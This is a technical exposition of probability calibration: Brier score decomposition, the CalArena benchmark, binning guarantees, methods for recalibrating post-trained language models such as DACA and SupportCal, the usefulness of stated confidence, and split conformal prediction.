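The correct map and the constant have equally good ECE. The constant's Brier score is no better than the base model's, because the constant removes 0.04 of calibration error but adds 0.04 of refinement error. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does, and the constant has a better log loss than the base model. An imperfect correction can therefore improve one proper score without improving another, although the best correction is the same under both.

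The correct map leaves the refinement error at 0.21, and no other map could have lowered it. A map's only input is p, so it gives the same output to all cases with the same p. Splitting such a group would require information about the original input that p does not contain. If the map gives a different output for each value of p, the groups and their true frequencies stay the same, and so does the refinement error. If it gives the same output for several values of p, it merges their groups, and the refinement error rises by the variance of c within the merged group. That variance is 0.04 when two groups of equal size have true frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3.

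The drop in Brier score after recalibration equals the fall in calibration error minus the rise in refinement error. If the score improves, the recalibration map must have reduced calibration error by more than it increased refinement error. This works only for comparing maps on one base model, because different models usually differ in refinement before recalibration.

### Nearly 2,000 comparisons

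In CalArena, a benchmark of post-hoc calibration methods, Berta and colleagues mainly measure post-hoc improvement, which is the loss on test data before the correction minus the loss after it. They prefer the Brier score because a single confident mistake can make the log loss infinite. However, the Brier score is less sensitive to errors in the predicted probabilities of rare events. Predicting 0.001 where the true rate is 0.01 adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, but 0.014 to the expected log loss.

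Each of the 1,791 experiments pairs a dataset with a trained model and uses the model's stored predictions on calibration and test cases. Most use tabular data, such as customer records. The tabular models include logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and recent neural networks pretrained on many tables. The image models range from old convolutional networks to vision transformers. The two-class and multiclass experiments each compare 19 methods, except on ImageNet, where many are too slow.

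The table shows the average improvement in Brier score for the best method, temperature scaling, and histogram binning with ten equally full bins. Negative values mean the method made the score worse.

| Models and data | Experiments | Best method | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 832 | 0.0036 (quadratic scaling) | 0.0024 | −0.0044 |
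| Recent tabular, two classes | 314 | 0.0025 (quadratic scaling) | 0.0014 | −0.0030 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 0.0348 (Venn-Abers) | 0.0281 | 0.0260 |
| Classical tabular, more classes | 520 | 0.0065 (CatBoost) | 0.0041 | −0.0439 |
| Recent tabular, more classes | 84 | 0.0003 (spline) | −0.0002 | −0.0181 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 0.0517 (structured matrix scaling) | 0.0409 | −0.0510 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 0.0042 (ensemble temperature scaling) | 0.0032 | −0.6506 |

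Venn-Abers fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and combines the two resulting probabilities. CatBoost is a boosted-tree classifier, used here with the base model's probabilities as inputs. The spline method fits a smooth curve with a penalty on bending. Ensemble temperature scaling averages the rescaled probabilities with the original ones and with 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

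Recalibration gained little on tabular data. The best result for classical two-class models was 0.0036, with a 95% interval of ±0.0039, which includes zero. Berta and colleagues caution that such intervals are less informative than usual because the size of the improvement varies so much between datasets. Their main ranking instead uses win rates. A method's win rate is the share of competing methods it beats on an experiment, averaged over experiments, and the uncorrected model counts as a competitor. For classical two-class models, the highest win rate was around 0.6 and the uncorrected model's was around 0.5. For recent two-class models, spline calibration, quadratic scaling and beta calibration each exceeded 0.7, and the uncorrected model was below 0.5.

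Correction mattered far more in vision than on tabular data. The uncorrected model's win rate was below 0.2 in both the two-class and multiclass experiments. Platt scaling on the logits had the highest win rate in the two-class experiments, at more than 0.8, and structured matrix scaling had the highest in the multiclass experiments, at close to 0.95. But the 13 two-class experiments come from only three datasets. A high win rate can also accompany a tiny improvement, as on ImageNet, where ensemble temperature scaling beat nearly every other method but the best gain in Brier score was about as small as on tabular data.

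Berta and colleagues, who created CalArena, also invented structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, and had earlier tested both on predictions from the repository that supplies the benchmark's classical tabular experiments. The two methods' success in CalArena therefore deserves some caution. Still, beta and spline calibration, which other people developed, do nearly as well for two classes, and the data and code are public. The calibration cases were also used to choose the tabular models' settings, so those models may look slightly better on these cases than on new ones. That would make it harder for any method to find the right correction.

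Ranking the methods by ECE would have led to very different advice. On classical two-class models, histogram binning with equal numbers of examples in each bin improved the ECE the most of all 19 methods, by 0.0244, but had the worst Brier score. On ImageNet, it improved the ECE by 0.0284 but lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points.

The size of the bins explains most of that collapse. The method makes a separate ten-bin map for each of the 1,000 equally common classes. The top bin for "goldfish" holds the tenth of all images with the highest goldfish probabilities. Only one image in a thousand shows a goldfish, so even if every goldfish lands in that bin, they make up just 1% of it. An image that had a 99% goldfish probability now gets about 1%, the same as it gets for the roughly 100 other classes whose top bins include it. The predictions score as well calibrated on ECE because their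 confidence is tiny and most of them are wrong.

Berta and colleagues conclude more generally that smooth calibration maps work better than stepped ones. Their evidence is good for histogram binning on tabular data but weaker for isotonic regression. Joining the steps of isotonic regression with sloping lines improved the average Brier score on all four tabular benchmarks and on ImageNet, but slightly worsened it on the two smaller image benchmarks. All methods ran with fixed settings, so histogram binning might have done better with a different number of bins.

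A side experiment compared logits with log-probabilities as inputs to a calibration map. On ImageNet, vector scaling of raw logits never improved on the base model and did much worse than vector scaling of log-probabilities. We would expect this if the arbitrary overall level of the logits acts as noise. On the smaller image benchmark, the choice made no clear difference.

CalArena contains no language models. Berta and colleagues call them an open challenge and note that next-token prediction has so many classes that few of the methods would be applicable. The benchmark's closest case is ImageNet, where only methods with one or a few parameters, or with strong penalties, clearly helped.

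### What finite data can guarantee

Histogram binning has one advantage that a benchmark of average performance doesn't measure. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied what a method can promise for every base model and every data distribution, assuming only that the calibration and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The promise has the form

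P(|c − h(X)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where h(X) is the corrected probability and c is the true frequency of positives among cases with that corrected probability. They prove that ε can shrink to zero as the calibration set grows only if the corrected probabilities take at most countably many values. Histogram binning meets this condition. Platt scaling and temperature scaling don't.

Suppose a model's outputs never repeat, and its labels could arise in one of two ways. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss. In the second, a coin toss has fixed the label for each possible output in advance, so the true frequency at any particular output is either 0 or 1. A calibration set looks the same either way, because no output occurs in it twice. A map that returns 0.5, or values very near it, is almost perfectly calibrated in the first scenario and wrong by about 0.5 on every case in the second, and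 its user could not tell from any finite amount of data which scenario holds.

The second world is absurd as a description of a real classifier, because an output of 0.8100 could mean a certain yes and 0.8101 a certain no. If the true frequency changes gradually with the output, a smooth map can be very well calibrated, but Kumar and colleagues note that nobody can verify such smoothness in practice. The theorem therefore shows that temperature scaling can't have a guarantee without further assumptions. It doesn't show that temperature scaling usually fails, which would be a much stronger result.

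With bins, outputs do repeat, and labels accumulate for each one. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed frequency in a bin with m labels is off by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

About 265 labels per bin, or 2,650 in total, are enough for all ten bins to be within 0.1 of their true frequencies with 90% probability. With 400 labels in total, the same calculation guarantees only an error below 0.26, which is too loose to be of much use. A single bin needs only about 150 labels for the 0.1 guarantee, but it gives every case the same probability. This least informative map is the easiest to guarantee because the guarantee covers only calibration.

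This calculation assumes that the bin edges were fixed beforehand. If the same data determine both the edges and the frequencies, the labels in a bin might no longer behave like fresh draws. Splitting the calibration set avoids the problem but wastes data. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that the earlier theorem for split data requires about 17,500 cases for ten bins and a weaker guarantee, that 90% of predictions on average are within 0.1. They call this conservative and prove that splitting is unnecessary. If the edges are scores from the sorted calibration data, then, given the edges, the cases between two of them are still independent draws from that part of the distribution. In their test on credit-default data with 1,000 calibration cases, about 79% of predictions were within 0.05 of the observed frequency without splitting and 63% with it.

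Kumar and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. Their scaling-binning method fits a smooth curve such as Platt's, sorts the curve's outputs into bins, and returns each bin's average output instead of its average label. The outputs vary less than labels of 0 and 1, so their averages are less noisy. With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning. The proof that the result is well calibrated assumes that the chosen family of curves contains a nearly correct one, so it doesn't hold for every distribution. Because binning limits the method to a finite list of outputs, the user can check the calibration error on fresh labels.

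In CalArena, scaling-binning had the second-worst Brier score on both two-class tabular benchmarks, ahead of only histogram binning with equal numbers of examples in each bin. Refinement error can easily cause this. If the correct probabilities are spread evenly over a bin of width 0.2, replacing them with their average adds 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, to the Brier score, which is nearly as much as the best method gained on classical two-class models. In the two-class image experiments, where there was a lot of miscalibration to remove, both binning methods improved the score by more than 0.025.

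More labels allow narrower bins, which discard less of the detail in the model's probabilities. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* applies binning to models that give a probability for every pixel of an image, so even 50 labelled images provide a very large number of labels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label and can't be treated as independent draws, so the paper derives an inequality that allows for this dependence. It reports that the binned map also outperforms other post-hoc methods in practice. With a tabular model and a few hundred labels, a smooth map is likely to give better probabilities, but without a proof that they are calibrated.

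### When people disagree about the label

Every measure so far takes the test labels as given. Many datasets give each case a single label chosen by majority vote, which removes disagreement from the data. If 60 of 100 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, the label is the first answer. A model that can recognise such cases should give that answer a probability near 1 to predict the label, but 0.6 to predict what a randomly chosen person would say.

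*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measures how much this matters for temperature scaling. The study uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 images, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, Dogah fits one temperature to single labels in a validation set and another to the human label shares in half of the test set. Dogah then compares the Brier scores from the two temperatures on the other half, computed here as the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the label shares.

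The temperature fitted to single labels did worse than the other temperature in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The other temperature was always higher, about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for language. Isotonic regression gave similar results, so a more flexible map didn't solve the problem.

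Dogah attributes the gap to temperature scaling's reliance on single labels, but in theory that can't be quite right. If each single label came from a randomly chosen person, expected log loss would be lowest at the same temperature as with the full label shares, and the single labels would only add noise. The bias comes from the vote, or from other differences between the two fits.

The temperature fitted to label shares also minimised the Brier score on cases from the same source as the final test, while the other minimised the log loss on validation data. ChaosNLI also consists of deliberately ambiguous items. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to label shares had a lower ECE even against the majority labels. For the small language model DistilBERT, on the items where the gap was largest, the ECE was 0.041 instead of 0.241. So the temperature from the validation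 set was badly wrong for these items even for predicting the majority label, and disagreement can't fully explain the 0.134.

The evidence that the gap grows with model size is weak too. The gap rises from 0.045 to 0.053 across three models on one half of ChaosNLI and falls from 0.134 to 0.074 on the other. Dogah treats the second half as inconclusive because accuracy there was only 50–53%, which he calls near chance, though chance is 33% with three answers. On the first half, the largest model was also right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest. The image results are cleaner. For ResNet-50, for example, both temperatures gave nearly the same ECE against single labels, but people rarely disagree about those images. A fairer test for language would fit both temperatures to the same ambiguous items with the same loss and change only the labels.

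## Recalibrating language models after post-training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax, so it works like a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, while post-trained models tend to be overconfident. Almost everyone uses the post-trained version, so it is usually the one that needs recalibrating.

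### Tokens, answers and words

People use "confidence" for three different quantities in a language model, and a method that corrects one may do nothing for the others.

The softmax gives the probability of a token directly, and in a multiple-choice test a single token is the whole answer. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the probabilities of A, B, C and D form a four-class prediction, and temperature scaling works as it does for any classifier.

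For an open question, the probability that the answer is right can't be read from a single token, because the same answer can begin in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". One way to estimate the probability is to sample many answers, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share. Another, known as P(True), is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the token "true" or "yes".

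A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "very high". This is possible even when a company provides only the text of the replies. But the log loss trains the model only to predict which number a writer would have put there, which has no direct connection with how often the model is right.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured all three kinds of confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They calculated the ECE over all four options. The pretrained Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.10 for the option tokens, 0.04 for P(True) and 0.52 for stated percentages. Stated percentages were poorly calibrated even before post-training, with an ECE of at least 0.17 in all six pretrained models.

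### Why pretraining can calibrate whole answers

Suppose a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a set of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. Lowering 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673, if we treat all the other answers as one. Training that minimises log loss should make such an easy improvement.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from tokens to meanings. Their result applies to any rule that sorts whole answers into groups, for example by meaning. They prove that the model's confidence in its most likely group is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind lowers the log loss. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer in that group by a factor that may depend only on the group's current probability,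 then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

In the example, the factor is 0.643. But a language model can only change the probabilities of tokens, one after another. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the favoured group given the text so far, and g′ the same probability after one more token. To apply a factor c to the group, the model has to multiply that token's probability by

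(1 + (c − 1)g′) / (1 + (c − 1)g).

Suppose the group is "Paris" and g is 0.7 before the first word. If an opening makes Paris certain, g′ is 1 and the opening's probability is multiplied by 0.857. If it rules Paris out, g′ is 0 and the factor is 1.33. The opening "The" may leave g at 0.7, so its probability doesn't change. The model can therefore make the adjustment easily only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to predict which answer is true.

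To conclude from the theorem that real models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, including on each kind of question taken separately. They tested the consequences in over 650 evaluations, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. For every question they drew 50 answers and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all cases, the small ones about as well as the large ones.

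Pretrained models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. This fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The models were underconfident on grade-school problems, where the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but its share was well below 100%. That share is still a fair estimate of how often a single run succeeds, but it is too low as an estimate of how often the majority vote is right.

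To test this more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated where the add-on's predictions were more accurate. They tested only five sizes of one pretrained model, with three styles of answer, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between reasoning first and answering immediately.

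### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning, often the first stage of post-training, still minimises log loss, but on example answers. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that for some question answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that gives A with probability q and B otherwise receives an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, whereas expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.6.

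Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, doesn't use a proper score for the answers either. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: pretrained, fine-tuned on examples, and fine-tuned and then trained with DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B at successive stages of post-training on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. The ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after final reinforcement learning. So fine-tuning with log loss can also harm calibration. A proper score favours the right probabilities for the training data, and example answers written for an assistant may have little in common with a medical exam.

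The chat format makes calibration slightly worse than post-training alone does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran post-trained models with and without the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Averaged over six models, post-training alone raised the ECE of the option tokens by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Adding the chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1.

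### Copying the pretrained model's confidence

A temperature fitted on labelled questions can undo much of this, but labels for medicine or mathematics are expensive. Unlabelled questions are easy to collect, and for many open models the pretrained version is also available. One could therefore choose the temperature T that brings the post-trained probabilities q(T) as close as possible to the pretrained probabilities p, by minimising the average of

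Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i(T))

over the questions. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and it requires no labels.

The method goes wrong when the two models choose different answers, because the pretrained model's confidence estimates the chance that its own answer is right. For example, the pretrained model might give A 0.50, B 0.15, C 0.20 and D 0.15 on each of 100 four-option questions. If these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, A is right on 50 questions and B on 15. The post-trained model has learned something extra. It chooses A on 80 questions and is right on 48, and it chooses B on the other 20 and is right on 12, so its accuracy is 60% in both groups. Its logits are 4 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so its confidence is always 0.95.

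Copying the pretrained distribution on the 20 disagreements would give B a probability of 0.15, although B is right on 60% of them. That probability was correct across all 100 questions, but the post-trained model picked out the ones where B was likely. Temperature scaling can't reach 0.15 because it never lowers the top option's probability below 1/4, so the fit keeps raising T towards infinity. The table shows the temperature fitted to each choice of data.

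| Data used for the fit | Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 disagreements, copying p | infinite | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| All 100 questions, copying p | 4.9 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 80 agreements, copying p | 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All 100 questions, with labels | 2.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Luo and colleagues propose the third option, which they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). It gives disagreements zero weight and then applies the resulting temperature to every question. In the example, this is much better than copying everything, but it still leaves the model underconfident. A pretrained model that is calibrated on all questions may not be calibrated on those where a better model agrees with it. Agreement is evidence that A is right, and it raises the true frequency of A being right from 50% to 60%.

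In the paper's tests, DACA removed most of the overconfidence. Over the 57 subjects of MMLU, it lowered the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, while temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7%. For Yi-1.5 34B, temperature scaling with labels did slightly better, at 8.6% against DACA's 9.5%. The labelled fits had only a small validation set for each subject, so these results don't show that labels are worthless. DACA can also use a reference model that the post-trained model wasn't built from. With the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. On TruthfulQA, a set of open questions that invite common misconceptions, applying DACA to P(True) lowered the ECE of the post-trained Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0% to 5.2%.

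### Using the disagreements after all

DACA discards the questions on which the pretrained and post-trained models choose different options, which removes a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that the two versions of a typical model disagreed on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA's mathematical word problems. When they added these questions back into the fit, the ECE fell until about half were included and then rose.

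Their method, SupportCal, includes every disagreement at a reduced weight. It divides the pretrained probability of the post-trained model's choice by the largest pretrained probability, which gives 0.15/0.50 = 0.30 in the example. It then computes the same ratio for a few other pretrained models of similar size and multiplies 0.30 by the average of those ratios. If the average is 0.40, the question gets a weight of 0.12, while agreements keep a weight of 1.

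They also derive a condition for the fitted temperature to be finite. For each question, they average the post-trained logits, weighted by the pretrained probabilities, and subtract the logits' plain average. The best temperature is finite if and only if the weighted mean of these differences over all questions is positive. This corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature for a single question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the chosen option a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. The claim holds for two options, and also in the example, where the other logits are equal. It fails when the post-trained logits are 1, 4, 0 and 0 and the pretrained probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. The chosen option, the second, has a pretrained probability below 1/4, but the difference is 1.30 − 1.25 = 0.05, so the best temperature is finite, about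 55, though too high to be useful.

SupportCal lowered the average ECE from DACA's 6.65% to 5.07% across 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA, and from 7.79% to 5.70% across seven on MathQA. Most of the improvement over the uncorrected models came from DACA. For example, Gemma 3 12B's ECE fell from 38.0% to 5.4% with DACA and to 4.5% with SupportCal. In the example with 100 questions, SupportCal would have made calibration slightly worse, because disagreements raise the temperature, which was already too high. Disagreements help on real benchmarks, which suggests that agreements alone tend to give too low a temperature there, perhaps because questions on which two models agree are easier. The extra pretrained models are weaker evidence than they seem, because SupportCal selects the ones that, on average, most support the post-trained model's choices.

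Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, apply the final linear layer of the pretrained and post-trained models to the activations of every earlier layer, which gives a set of option probabilities at each depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions stay close together on questions where they agree, except that the post-trained one is more confident at the final layer. Where they disagree, the probabilities separate sharply at one intermediate layer.

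Their method, Dual-Align, finds the layer with the largest jump in the divergence between the two models and uses the size of the jump as a weight w between 0 and 1. The loss for a question is

(1 − w) × (divergence of the final probabilities) + w × (H_post(T) − H_pre)².

H is the entropy of a softmax over the chosen token's logits at each layer from the jump onwards, so it is high when those logits are nearly equal. The post-trained models examined had unusually low H where their confidence was extreme, and Dual-Align picks the temperature that brings H closer to the pretrained model's value.

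On MMLU, Dual-Align lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, while DACA lowered it to 7.8% and a temperature fitted with labels lowered it to 1.5%. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE was 23.8% without correction, 16.8% with DACA and 5.2% with Dual-Align. Dual-Align's gains are large, but the reason for them is less clear than for DACA's. Entropy across layers does not measure whether answers are right, so there is no obvious reason for matching it to give the correct temperature. Dual-Align also needs the internal activations of both models, so it cannot be used on GPT-4o or other models that companies offer only as a service.

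All three methods rely on the pretrained model being calibrated for the task, which nobody can check without labels. Among the six pretrained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, Gemma 3 27B had the highest ECE for its option tokens, at 0.103, while the others were between 0.040 and 0.066. That may partly explain why DACA helped it so little on MMLU.

### Whose answer it is

Another problem with asking a model for its confidence is that the result depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They tested all four options in both places, so the "own" answer was often one the model would not have chosen. They then asked the model for its confidence in three ways.

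| Way of asking | Average rise in confidence for "own" answers | Average rise in ECE | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Stated in words | 26.8 points | 26.1 points | 22.2 points |

The first two columns of figures are averages over six open models, whose results differed widely. For confidence stated in words, the rise was 46 points in Qwen3 30B and 2.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared with open questions and grade-school mathematics, where the average rise was between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

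The exact sizes should be treated with some caution, because the prompts for stated percentages also differ in wording: one asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". And because three of the four options are always wrong, anything that raises confidence overall will raise the ECE. Still, the direction was the same for every model and every way of asking.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This adds no expense and requires no labels, but it only reduces the problem. Since exactly one of the four options is right, the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the question was asked, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. A calibration map fitted under one presentation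 will be wrong for the other, so the presentation has to stay fixed.

### Calibrated, but hardly useful

Stated confidence is easy to recalibrate with labels. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, did so and then measured whether the corrected figures helped anyone decide when to trust an answer. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines a user with a threshold t who accepts the answer if the stated confidence s is at least t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and rejecting the answer earns 0. A user with t = 0.9 loses 9 points from a mistake and one with t = 0.5 loses 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a score of

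s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.5 scores −0.19, and one with 0.99 scores −3.62. If the stated confidence is s and the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest at s = p, so the score is proper.

Wu and colleagues asked models for short answers to factual questions from SimpleQA, a deliberately hard collection, and for a confidence in each answer. They then adjusted the confidences using isotonic regression fitted on separate labelled questions. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula above, gives the expected score for a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

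| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Score before | Score after | Same confidence every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

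The corrected models do very well on ECE, but they barely beat the score of 0 that a user would get by ignoring the model altogether. Within the margin of error, they also do no better than giving the same confidence figure for every question. If Llama's confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it would have scored 0.194.

Isotonic regression removed the considerable harm caused by taking the stated confidences at face value. Like any calibration map, it couldn't lower the refinement error, and the stated confidences ranked the answers poorly to begin with. If we accept Llama's answers one by one, from most to least confident, the error rate among the accepted answers averages 75% over the whole process, compared with 81% for a random order.

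Changing the prompt can help without labels. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each and kept the most likely one, Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. All five models improved but still scored below 0, and the ordering of the answers hardly changed.

### Changing the training instead

If training removes information from the model's confidence, it may be better to change the training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adapting Qwen3 models to a task with 500 labelled examples. These were supervised fine-tuning on the decision alone and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers with written reasoning and makes the better ones more likely. In one task, content moderation, the model labels a prompt safe or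 unsafe, and its confidence is the probability of that final token.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts from the OpenAI Moderation collection, which also supplied the training examples, and on XSTest, which didn't.

| Test and training | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, before adaptation | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.9% | 3.9% |
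| Reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| XSTest, before adaptation | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.8% | 13.5% |

A model that is always completely certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. Before adaptation and after reinforcement learning, the model's ECE was nearly equal to its error rate, so its confidence carried almost no information. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE mainly by making the model more accurate. Across all tasks and model sizes, models trained with reinforcement learning were about 3 points more accurate than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

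Yaldiz and colleagues trace the problem to the written reasoning. Once the model has written that a prompt is dangerous, the final token just repeats that conclusion. If seven of ten attempts at a prompt end in "unsafe" and three in "safe", each with a final-token probability of 0.99, the model's overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.7, but a user who sees one attempt sees 0.99. Sampling ten times would reveal the 0.7 but take ten times the computation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't fix this by rewarding attempts with more suitable final probabilities, because the starting model hardly ever produces such attempts.

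Their remedy adjusts the probability of the final token directly during reinforcement learning. They report that it preserves accuracy and lowers the ECE by up to 9 points. A reduction of that size can't close the whole gap to supervised fine-tuning on a test of common-sense questions, where the smallest model had an ECE of 24.4% after reinforcement learning and 7.4% after supervised fine-tuning.

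*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training for a different reason. A temperature that suits one dataset often doesn't suit another, and a general assistant has to handle many. The paper's method, CALM, uses bilevel optimisation, which nests one problem inside another. The inner problem trains the weights with log loss, after vector scaling of the token logits. The outer problem chooses the scaling's factors and offsets to maximise the entropy of the predictions on separate inputs, which needs no labels. Solving this exactly would require second derivatives over billions of weights, so CALM uses a few ordinary training steps instead.

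Jin and colleagues tested CALM on four open models that preference training had left overconfident. They report good calibration, with the clearest advantage on data from fields outside the training examples. However, the objective is crude, because maximum entropy means equal probability for every token, which is as wrong as complete certainty. Jin and colleagues argue that a model moving from one extreme to the other may pass through the right level of confidence, but only the inner problem keeps it from going too far. A flexible enough network could also cancel the factors and offsets by changing its own logits.

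A post-hoc correction can follow any of these kinds of training. Jin and colleagues treat temperature scaling as a competitor to CALM, but Luo and colleagues applied DACA after each stage of Llama 3.1 8B's post-training. DACA reduced the ECE on MedMCQA from 14.9% to 4.6% for the supervised fine-tuned model, from 25.1% to 5.4% for the DPO model and from 25.2% to 6.0% for the model after the final reinforcement learning. The Brier score fell from 0.237 to 0.213 for the first model and from 0.282 to 0.212 for each of the other two. At least for these multiple-choice questions, a single temperature could repair almost all the extra damage from the later stages.

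## How conformal prediction guarantees coverage

Unlike temperature scaling, conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any base model, and it needs only nine calibration cases for a 90% target. People who add it to a finished model nearly always use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data.

### The algorithm and the proof

The user chooses an error rate α and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when class y fits the model's output for input x badly. The rest takes three steps:

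1. Compute the score of the true class for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let the threshold q be the kth smallest of these scores.
3. For a new input x, return every class y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score.

The set contains the true class exactly when that class's score, s₂₀, is at most q. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, nothing distinguishes it from them, so s₂₀ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It is at most q, the 18th smallest of the other 19 scores, exactly when it takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This assumes that no two scores are equal, but ties can only raise the coverage.

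For any n, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The extra 1 counts the new case. With 20 calibration cases, simply taking the 90th percentile would mean using the 18th smallest score, which gives a coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The algorithm uses the 19th and gets 90.5%. With eight cases, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method has to return every class.

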